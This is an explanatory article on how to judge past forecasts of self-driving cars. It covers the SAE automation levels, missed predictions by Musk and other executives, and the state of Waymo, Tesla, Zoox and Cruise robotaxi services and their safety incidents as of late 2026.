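# Were the "full self-driving" forecasts wrong? How to judge a technology prediction that has come partly true

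## What does "self-driving" mean, and what has to be judged?

A self-driving car, in the everyday sense, takes people where they want to go while nobody in it drives. From about 2015, carmakers, technology firms, academics and bettors forecast when such cars would arrive, and many named a year.

Since 14 October 2026 anyone in San Diego has been able to download an app and hail a taxi with no driver, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Lois, a 93-year-old who lives in San Diego, appeared in a Tesla video in July 2026, visiting family in a car with software called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". She still has to watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. The software can drive almost anywhere under supervision but does not make the car autonomous, according to Tesla's support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.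 In October 2026 owners still did not have unsupervised driving, which Tesla was promising for customers' cars the following year, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

Today, a member of the public can ride in a self-driving car in San Diego, but a Tesla driver cannot take a nap while the car drives. To judge whether an old forecast of self-driving cars was right, we have to decide which of these two facts it was about, and the word "self-driving" is little help.

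Most of the American part of this history involves four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driving. Its public service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, sells driving software to private owners. In 2025 it also opened a small taxi service in Austin, at first with a safety monitor, a company employee in the car who can stop it or take over. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to run a regular robotaxi service in the downtown of a major US city, San Francisco. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it a year later. Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in vehicles that have no steering wheel. The details on Tesla's taxis, Cruise and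 Zoox come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who made dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and scores them publicly every New Year's Day.

### Who drives, who watches, who takes over

People usually classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE International, an engineering society, published in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE advises against the term "self-driving". Some people use it for a car with no driver present, others for a car whose user is not doing the driving, and others for a car in which a system does any part of the driving. By the last definition, a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is self-driving.

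SAE's levels depend on how a human and a system divide three tasks. The first is steering and controlling speed. The second is watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. The third is taking over when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of what its makers designed it for, and then either driving on or bringing the car to a safe stop.

| Level | SAE's name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and reacts | Takes over when the system cannot continue | Where it works |
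|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system share it | Human | Human | Set conditions only |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Set conditions only |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, when alerted | Set conditions only |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Set conditions only |
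| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the human is the driver, however little there is to do. According to SAE's plain-language chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Tesla's system is Level 2 even for the drivers described in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), because they are still responsible for the car on every one of those trips.

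At Level 3 the person can stop watching the road but has to stay available. SAE's example is a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams. If it reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps operating for at least several seconds while that person takes the wheel. At Level 4 no such person is necessary. If a part fails, the system itself has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Anyone in the car is a passenger and can sleep. Robotaxis are the standard example of Level 4, although Brooks thinks the existing ones fall somewhat short because they call on remote staff.

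Two quirks of the scale cause trouble for anyone using it to judge a forecast.

An SAE level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so a single car can have features at several levels. SAE's list of Level 4 features includes valet parking, where the car drops its owner off and finds a space. A carmaker that promised "Level 4 cars by 2021" could therefore, strictly speaking, have kept its promise with a car that could park itself but do nothing else unaided.

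The other is that the manufacturer assigns the level, based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE says that no set of tests can establish a level conclusively. If a company is developing a Level 4 system and puts a test driver behind the wheel to catch its mistakes, SAE still classes the system as Level 4 and calls it incorrect to label it Level 2. That makes sense for engineers, who need to know what they are building, but the level doesn't show how often the system fails. A prototype whose test driver has to intervene every few miles and a taxi that runs for months without trouble can both be Level 4.

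Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found a gap between what it offers and what these groups understand and need. They also concluded that it is hard to come up with a clearly better scheme. One simpler option is to classify the trip, as the website Newly Possible does in its *Driving Automation Definitions*. One of its categories is for trips in which you must drive the whole way, and another is for trips in which you will not need to drive for any reason and are not allowed to. These two categories cover Lois and the Waymo passenger without using numbers.

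### One city and everywhere

Most of the difficulty is hidden in the last column of the table. SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

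Unlike Level 4, which always has a limited domain, Level 5 allows no restrictions such as a list of cities or a rule against snow. A Level 5 system must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably handle. SAE lets a Level 5 car pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road, since a person would be stuck there too. The car may also stay inside the United States if only the law prevents it from crossing into Canada.

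This makes "Level 4 in one city" and "Level 5 everywhere" very different claims, even though the numbers are adjacent. SAE objects to calling a low-speed Level 4 vehicle in a city centre "fully automated" because someone who cannot drive, like Lois, could use it for trips inside the city centre but would need a Level 5 car to go everywhere that other people can drive themselves.

The numbers also don't rank systems by how hard they are to build. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of the way. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The same problem arises in comparing the San Diego pair. Tesla's software works on any type of road but needs a person watching, while Waymo's needs nobody at the wheel but stays within the areas that Waymo serves. It isn't obvious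 which of the two is further along, and comparing their levels doesn't answer the question.

A company's service map doesn't necessarily show everywhere its cars can drive. SAE warns that the limits of a domain may come from business decisions about revenue or risk as well as from the technology, so an outsider often can't tell whether a city is missing because the cars would fail there or because the company doesn't yet expect to make money there.

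Experts have long kept the two claims apart. In *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?*, Ziegler (2023) asked Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, about Level 5. Rajkumar replied that it might never be possible, or was at least many years or decades away, and that he expected "more limited but very useful solutions" sooner. Anyone who treated his answer as a single forecast about self-driving cars would not know how to judge it.

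### Watching, taking over and helping from afar

Some words for the human's part in all this need pinning down.

Driving is supervised when a human has to watch the road and be ready to step in at once, and unsupervised otherwise. By this definition a Level 3 car is unsupervised even though its user can't go to sleep, so "unsupervised" does not necessarily mean that the driver's seat can be empty.

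A disengagement happens when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. In a Tesla, the driver can cause one by pressing the brake pedal or turning the wheel. A Level 2 system disengages as soon as the driver requests it, whereas a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is through a tight curve. A raw count of disengagements therefore mixes quite different events.

In remote assistance, a distant human advises a car that keeps control of its own driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant human does some or all of the steering and braking in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation. SAE added both terms to its standard in 2021, when the interviewer in SAE International's *SAE revises levels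 of driving automation* (2021) described them as slightly ahead of where the industry was. They have since become central to an argument over whether robotaxis should be called "driverless".

### The six parts of a forecast

A forecast, here, is a statement about what will happen by some date, with or without a probability attached. Every forecast about self-driving cars takes a position on six things, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

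- What the car can do: keep its lane on a freeway, park, or complete a whole trip from door to door. This includes whether it can do so once, for an audience, or every day.
- Where: the operational design domain, from a few streets in good weather to every road a person could drive.
- Without whom: nobody steering, nobody watching, nobody in the driver's seat, no employee on board, or no helper at the other end of a data link.
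- For whom: taxi riders or private owners.
- At what scale: one car, a paid service in one city, or a large share of all the cars on the road.
- By when.

The forecast "self-driving cars by 2020", of a sort common a decade ago, states a date and leaves almost everything else open. Even the date is a little vague, since "by 2020" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. If each of the six parts has just two plausible readings, the phrase covers 2^6 = 64 different forecasts. A few of those make no sense, such as a taxi that works only on the freeway, but dozens are left, and two readings per part is a low estimate.

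Many of these readings are nested, so if a demanding one comes true, the easier ones below it do too, but not the reverse. A car that can drive anywhere can drive in Phoenix, and a car that needs nobody on board needs nobody watching from the driver's seat. A forecaster who can choose the reading afterwards will therefore pick an easy one, and an unfriendly critic will pick the hardest.

Taxis and private cars do not nest like this, so a company could succeed with one and fail with the other. Juergen Reers, a consultant at Accenture who also spoke to Ziegler, expected the sensors, maps and computers of a Level 4 vehicle to cost too much for an individual buyer, but thought shared vehicles running around the clock could absorb the expense. A taxi fleet also has staff to clean the cars, charge them and fetch the ones that get stuck, which private owners would have to do or arrange themselves.

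Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally made people think of a family car that needed no driver, and that they now use it for a service that feels like Uber without a driver. This makes it easy to judge a forecast made under the old meaning by the new one without noticing.

The words around a forecast sometimes clarify what "self-driving" means in it. Ziegler opens by recalling that, several years earlier, some car executives and technology experts had predicted that by about 2023 people would be watching television or even napping in their autonomous cars on the way to their destinations. This is far more specific than "self-driving cars", because it puts the person in the driver's seat of a private car, and the nap rules out Level 2 and Level 3. But it leaves open whether the car could drive in snow or on country roads, and how many people would own one.

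In January 2018, Brooks did most of this splitting in advance by giving separate dates for three services that could all be called "driverless taxis". Brooks predicted that a service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and restrictions on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2021. A service that could collect and drop people anywhere within a limited area would come no earlier than 2032. Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts would come no earlier than 2035.

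## What did the companies predict, and by what date?

Brooks was unusual in splitting the question into parts. Most companies gave a year and a phrase like "fully autonomous" without saying what they meant by it.

Most of the forecasts below come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a running list of announcements with dates and original sources. Musk's 2015 words come from an interview with Korosec (2015), *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. The 2019 forecast comes from a list by Hudson Labs (2026), and the 2025 one from Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). Brooks recorded the Waymo promise. In the last column, a forecast counts as true only if, by its due date, the promised technology was available to the people the company had in mind, with nobody in the car supervising it.

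| Made | Who | Forecast | Due | Outcome on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2012 | Google (co-founder Sergey Brin) | Driverless cars on the market | 2018 | Missed |
| Aug 2013 | Nissan (Andy Palmer) | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, able to handle city traffic | 2020 | Missed |
| Jan 2014 | Daimler (Dieter Zetsche) | Cars that need no human intervention could be on the market | 2025 | Missed |
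| Oct 2015 | Toyota | First models that drive themselves on highways | 2020 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Tesla (Musk) | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Apr 2016 | Volkswagen (Johann Jungwirth) | First self-driving cars on the market, from any maker | 2019 | Missed |
| May 2016 | General Motors (Richard Holman) | Most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road | 2020 or sooner | Missed, unless Waymo's first taxis count |
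| May 2016 | BMW | A self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | Missed |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, for taxi-style fleets | 2021 | Missed |
| Aug 2016 | Delphi and Mobileye, parts suppliers | A Level 4 system that any carmaker can buy | 2019 | Missed |
| Aug 2016 | nuTonomy, a start-up | Self-driving taxis in Singapore, then in ten cities | 2018, then 2020 | Missed |
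| Oct 2017 | Nvidia, a chipmaker (Jensen Huang) | "no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road" | Oct 2021 | Missed, unless Waymo's first taxis count |
| Apr 2019 | Tesla (Musk) | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| Jul 2025 | Tesla (Musk) | Robotaxi service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| By Jan 2025 | Waymo | Robotaxis in two more cities, Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Met |

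Two of the rows depend on Waymo's launch of driverless rides for the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. The other predictions that failed missed by a wide margin.

### Musk's moving date

In October 2014, according to Driverless Future, Musk thought that within five or six years people would be able to sleep through an entire car trip, and that regulators would need another two or three years. In September 2015 he expected the technology by 2018, and that December he thought it was about two years away. Each revision moved the date earlier, so with hindsight the 2014 forecast was the least wrong of the three.

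In the December 2015 interview, Musk gave two caveats that people tend to leave out. He told Korosec that regulators would take at least a year longer than the engineers, and five years or more in some places. He also said that, to succeed, the car should be less likely to have an accident than a person. Neither caveat changes his two-year forecast for the technology itself, which he called "a much easier problem than people think it is".

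Musk spoke of "level 4", but the article uses an older US government scale whose top level, 4, meant the car handled every safety-critical task for the whole trip. Korosec describes the goal as a car that can drive on any road in any condition, which is SAE's Level 5. Judging the quote by SAE's Level 4 would therefore hold Musk to a lower standard than the one he set.

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was now building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. According to Brooks's May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Musk also said that year that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. The coast-to-coast drive was the easier of the two to achieve, because it needed only one car and one trip on a route the company chose. In May 2019 Musk promised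 it again, by the end of that year, but Hudson Labs found that no such trip took place in time.

The busiest year for predictions was 2019. In February, Musk said that Full Self-Driving would be "feature-complete" by December and that drivers could expect to sleep through whole trips by the end of 2020. In April, at an investor event, he forecast a million robotaxis.

In the version of Musk's forecast that Brooks quotes from the journalist Victor Luckerson, the million referred to cars with self-driving hardware, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". Other people took it to mean a million working taxis, and Hudson Labs scores it that way. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the taxis if they appeared, and Brooks agreed to help him.

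Tesla delivered 367,500 cars in 2019 and 499,550 in 2020, according to Hudson Labs's figures. That is about 867,000 in two years, not far from a million, so the number of cars was not the obstacle. The forecast failed on software, because no Tesla could drive itself without someone watching.

In January 2020 Musk said "feature-complete" self-driving was a couple of months away. In April 2020 he said robotaxis would be ready that year and operating in some markets in 2021 if regulators agreed. In July 2020 he said Tesla was very close to Level 5, and in January 2021 he expected the software to become more reliable than a human driver within the year. flyingpenguin's blog post *Technopuff of Broken Promises* is openly hostile to Musk, but most of the dates since 2019 fit its observation that the deadline is usually the end of the current year.

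Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Musk promised a fully unsupervised version of Tesla's software in Texas before the end of the year. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin that June with a safety monitor in every car. According to PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*, a Hungarian article from June 2026, rides without a monitor began in January 2026. If the promise meant a few taxis in one Texan city, Musk missed it by weeks, a short delay compared with his other forecasts.

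Tesla's service was much smaller than Musk had forecast. In May 2025 he said Tesla could in theory have 10,000 cars on the first day. Fortune (2025) reported that there were about ten in July, and an observer had to stop one of them because it had not detected a train. That same month Musk told investors that Tesla's driverless rides would probably reach "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year. In October the target was 500 cars in Austin, but by November, according to Brooks, it was to double the fleet from 30 to 60. Musk also wanted the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, and Brooks found it in none of them.

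PCWPlus reports that in April 2026 Musk said unsupervised driving would not reach customers' own cars before the fourth quarter of 2026. On 21 October Tesla moved the date again, to the second quarter of 2027.

What Tesla promised changed along with the date. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the first step as owners adding their cars to the Tesla-managed taxi fleet. These cars would drive themselves only where Tesla's taxis already run, which in October meant parts of six metropolitan areas. In one of them, the San Francisco Bay Area, the taxis still had safety drivers. So Tesla could meet the 2027 date while an owner in Ohio still has to watch the road on every trip. That would fall far short of the 2014 promise of waking up at your destination. Anyone scoring the forecast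 should decide now which promise they are scoring.

### Four million cars with the wrong computer

When a company misses a predicted date, the technology could still arrive the next year. Tesla's 2016 claim about hardware was different because it described cars the company was already selling.

Tesla's Hardware 3 computer came out in 2019, so the 2016 cars had an older one. In 2026 Tesla admitted that Hardware 3 cannot run unsupervised driving. About four million cars have this computer, according to PCWPlus. Many of their owners had paid for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Capability" package, and no software update will give them that capability.

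Tesla took most of the year to make clear what it would do about this. In April it announced that it would retrofit the cars. Lambert reported that on the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades, though it was among the five that shareholders had voted for most. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that Musk gave a technical reason at the shareholder meeting. He said that because of a faulty controller, Hardware 3 can move data in and out of its memory at only an eighth of the speed of Tesla's current computer, when it should have managed a third. He called this a fundamental limitation.

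Schock, relying on two Tesla news sites' accounts of the meeting, considers the April retrofit effectively cancelled. Owners will get a reduced version of the current software, which they must supervise, and either a discount or the right to move their package to a new car. In the German hardware news item *Chipfehler*, Schilling calls the chip fault the "supposed" reason, and some caution is fair, since only Tesla can check it. But the cause matters less than the admission that the cars lacked the hardware they needed, because a later deadline can't make the 2016 statement true of them.

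### Twenty predictions from 2017

Musk was one of many executives who made such predictions. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) includes a graphic Brooks made in March 2017 of 20 predictions by industry executives. It shows the year each was made and the year it was due, with arrows on the ones that companies later walked back. When Brooks counted again in January 2026, 18 had fallen due, some of them seven years earlier, and none had come true by its date or since.

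Brooks's source was probably Driverless Future. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) mentions one of Brooks's entries, the 2015 forecast of an autonomous Tesla by 2018 with approval by 2021, which matches a headline on the site almost word for word. Of the 20 newest forecasts on the site in March 2017, exactly two were for dates after January 2026. If Driverless Future was the source, the entries can be compared with what the companies announced, and the forecasts vary a lot in how firm they were.

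Ford's forecast is the clearest miss. In August 2016 its chief executive, Mark Fields, announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. It was for fleets, and Fields expected to need several more years before selling one to the public. Ford repeated the date in January 2017. In May it replaced Fields with Jim Hackett, who had been running its self-driving unit. *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017) reported that by August he was reviewing the plan and had dropped the date. Ford appears on the site two more times, so the 18 misses come from fewer than 18 companies.

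The General Motors entry makes the company look worse than it should because it reads as a company forecast. Holman, the company's head of foresight and trends, was describing what most of the industry thought, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Your next car may be driverless* also reports the remark that way. It was probably correct as a description of opinion in 2016. Volkswagen's Jungwirth made a forecast, but did not claim that the cars would be Volkswagens. Toyota promised only highway driving.

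Palmer's forecast for Nissan, in the table above, is bolder than that of the chief executive, Carlos Ghosn. Ghosn committed the company to being "ready to introduce" a technology called Autonomous Drive by 2020, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nissan Says*. The Engineer reports that Nissan planned to be ready with several commercially viable "autonomous drive" vehicles by then. Because of the word "ready" and the capitalised product name, Ghosn's commitment could be read as something short of a forecast of driverless cars. But he was answering a question about when driverless cars would come, and it's hard to believe that the audience took him to mean anything less.

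In January 2026, Brooks's definition still ruled out even Waymo's service, with its remote staff. Half a year later, Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, loosened the definition and counted a Waymo-style service as enough to meet one of Brooks's own forecasts. It seems fair to judge the executives' forecasts by the same looser definition.

Even under a looser definition of "driverless", only two or three of the 18 forecasts would pass. Holman's remark would, since Waymo's public service in Phoenix began before the end of 2020. A forecast by Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, that Level 4 vehicles would reach the market by 2020 might also pass. A generous judge might add the US transportation secretary's 2015 forecast of driverless cars in use all over the world by 2025, although Waymo served only five cities, all American, at the end of 2025. The others promised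 a particular company's product, a car that people could buy, or large numbers by 2019, and they would fail under any definition of "driverless".

A list of dated forecasts also leaves out companies that never named a date, which includes most of the cautious ones. The record of zero out of 18 reflects very badly on the people who made announcements, but it is weaker evidence of what engineers privately expected.

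### Does lateness explain the score?

Musk's defenders often argue that his predictions do come true, just late. A list published by Hudson Labs can be used to test this. It covers 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla, made from February 2019 to May 2026. Hudson Labs sells research software and published the list to mark Tesla's earnings, with a link to its own platform, so the list is partly marketing, but each row gives a deadline, a verdict as of July 2026, a reason and sources.

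Hudson Labs grades a prediction "Yes" only if it came true by its deadline, and "No" if it came true later or not at all. Musk's forecast of more than 500,000 deliveries for 2020 is a "No" because Tesla delivered 499,550. His "feature-complete" prediction is also a "No", because Hudson Labs judged it against unsupervised driving. Musk could reply that a car can have all the features and still need supervision.

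The first 47 entries, which run to January 2022, have had the longest to come true. Two of them are not due until about 2030 and Hudson Labs could not settle a third, which leaves 44. The table shows the results for these under Hudson Labs's rule, and the results if late fulfilment counts in full.

| | Autonomy and robotaxis (11) | All other topics (33) | Total (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True by the deadline | 1 (9%) | 7 (21%) | 8 (18%) |
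| True by the deadline or later | 2 (18%) | 19 (58%) | 21 (48%) |

The total more than doubles depending on which rule is used. This increase is somewhat inflated because Musk forecast the same battery event three times, and it counts as late each time. The defenders have a point about factories and new models. The Cybertruck arrived about two years late, and the first cars from the Berlin factory a few months late.

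But only one of the missed self-driving forecasts came true late. The single "Yes" in that column is for releasing a limited test version of the software on 20 October 2020, the day Musk had named, and Hudson Labs notes that this was a forecast about a release, not about what the car could do. The late success is the forecast of robotaxis in some markets in 2021, and it counts only if one accepts the Austin launch of June 2025, which had about ten cars, each with a human monitor in the front seat. Without these two forecasts, the score for autonomy is zero out of nine under either rule.

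Another option is to give late predictions half marks, as MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical website, does. It calculates an accuracy of 24%. Of the 73 predictions it has resolved, 8 came true on time, 14 late and 5 in part. Counting only the 8 would give 11%. As the table also shows, a single accuracy figure for Musk depends heavily on how late predictions are scored, and readers seldom see that decision.

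### Waymo's record against its own announcements

Waymo's reputation for keeping promises is fairly recent. When it was still a project inside Google, Brin expected its cars to be on the market no later than 2018, but they were not. Chris Urmson, who led the project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. According to Brooks, by 2019 Urmson was running another company and expected them to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". Waymo's trial in Phoenix was then open to 400 pre-approved people and still had safety staff on board. Templeton's *2019 Results for the Autonomous Car Industry* also reports that Waymo moved more slowly that year than it had promised, that Cruise gave up its plan to launch a paid service, and that Daimler backtracked.

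In 2015, according to Korosec, Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020. The public opening in Phoenix in October 2020 just about meets that target, if Google meant a service in a few suburbs.

Since then Waymo has mostly announced which cities it would enter next. It promised Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and launched in both. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which would have taken it from five US cities to ten, and by that September it was in 14.

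These promises are much easier to keep than Tesla's. Waymo made them about a year ahead, for a service that already worked elsewhere, and it mostly had to get logistics and permits right. The promises also leave some room for interpretation about what counts as a launch. In Austin and Atlanta, people book through Uber and can ask for a Waymo but aren't guaranteed one. A city can also stay on the list while its service shrinks. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, as Brooks reports, but the number of cities did not change.

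Brooks notes that, as of January 2026, Waymo had given no date for starting service in any city that regularly gets heavy snow.

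## What can driverless cars do in late 2026, and where do they fail?

On 1 September 2026, Waymo began carrying the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Denver is a snowy city, and eight months earlier Brooks had noted that Waymo had no date for opening in one. Denver's first winter with Waymo has barely started, so it's too early to know how often snow will keep the cars off the road.

### How far Waymo has got

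Sources disagree even on the number of cities. In early September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave the number of metropolitan areas as 13, listed 14 in a table of Bloomberg figures, and added that San José would make it 15. In mid-November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15. The disagreement probably comes partly from whether neighbouring cities are counted as one. A forecast of "ten cities by 2026" would be correct on any of these counts, but whether a forecast of 15 was correct would depend on the count used.

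Waymo serves only part of each of these places. The zones in Herger's table total roughly 1,600 square miles, and range from 50 in each of Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa to more than 330 around San Francisco and 350 in Phoenix. Waymo added nearly 250 more in five cities in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). With these additions, the zones cover about 0.05 percent of the land area of the United States, though a much larger share of Americans live in them.

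Waymo's cars are easier to count, because the company has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, how many vehicles each recall covers. A robotaxi recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may go. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars running software from before November 2024. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two recalls in November 2026 that cover 4,488 cars each, apparently the whole fleet.

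The best ride figures come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission collects them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Herger's table lists a little over 2,100 cars in the state, which would mean about 24 rides per car per day. But Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, because July and August were weak.

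Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationwide is probably too high. It assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is nearly the regulator's total for all of California, including Los Angeles. California has somewhat more than half of the fleet, so if cars elsewhere are as busy, the national total is closer to 2.7 million.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand and cars scouting new territory, but the data aren't enough to determine the cause. Judgments of scale therefore depend on the unit, since Waymo's California mileage grew by 18% that quarter while its number of rides fell.

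Waymo says it has been adding airports to its service, most recently San Antonio's. Until November it also offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but it has now stopped them in all five, for the second time this year.

### Tesla's taxis and Tesla's customers

Tesla runs robotaxis in six metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones. Its first Miami zone covered West Miami and a strip towards two suburbs. According to Lambert, the cars keep to slower routes and largely avoid highways and the harder parts of town. The exception is Houston, where Tesla's zone covered about 250 square miles after an expansion in October, five times the size of Waymo's zone there in September. But a zone is only where the cars are allowed to go, and a small fleet spread over a large area may be of little use to riders.

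Tesla says its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised by October. Waymo covers that distance in California in less than six days. None of Tesla's unsupervised miles were in the Bay Area, where its taxis have safety drivers. Lambert attributes the safety drivers to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data it requires for any system above Level 2.

The software in customers' cars works in far more places than either taxi service. It steers, changes lanes, makes turns, stops at traffic lights and follows a route, all under the driver's supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of the software breaking traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. Drivers presumably correct many more mistakes than anyone reports, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the software would do alone.

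Mercedes-Benz went further than Tesla in one respect when it began offering a Level 3 feature in California and Nevada in 2023, though the feature works only in slow freeway traffic.

### Zoox, the Chinese services and the end of Cruise

Zoox opened to the public in September 2025 with free rides between fixed stops around the Las Vegas Strip, and added parts of San Francisco that November. The largest Chinese service, Baidu's Apollo Go, reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about 70% of Waymo's weekly rides in California a year later. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi too. Most forecasts from the last decade were not limited to one country, so these services count towards them as much as Waymo does.

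In the summer of 2023 Cruise would have been on this list too. On the night of 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, and the car then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A Level 4 car is supposed to pull over when something goes wrong, but here doing so made her injuries worse.

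Cruise described the first impact to reporters and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. The next day, its staff tried to play the full video for regulators but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor connection may have kept some officials from seeing it, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise soon stopped driverless rides everywhere. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

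Cruise met a fairly demanding forecast, a driverless taxi service in the middle of a major US city, but a few weeks later it no longer had one. Anyone scoring forecasts has to decide whether a service that has since ended still counts.

### Misreading the road

Most of the documented failures below are Waymo's. Waymo drives by far the most miles in the United States without a human driver on board, so it has more chances to fail and no driver to step in. The number of failures alone doesn't show that it is the worst driver among these companies.

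American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had long designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the school bus. Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

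Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children, and its system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. The cause was different from the one Waymo had fixed, since the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, but a child crossing the road would have been in the same danger.

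In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is somewhat encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't cite every violation.

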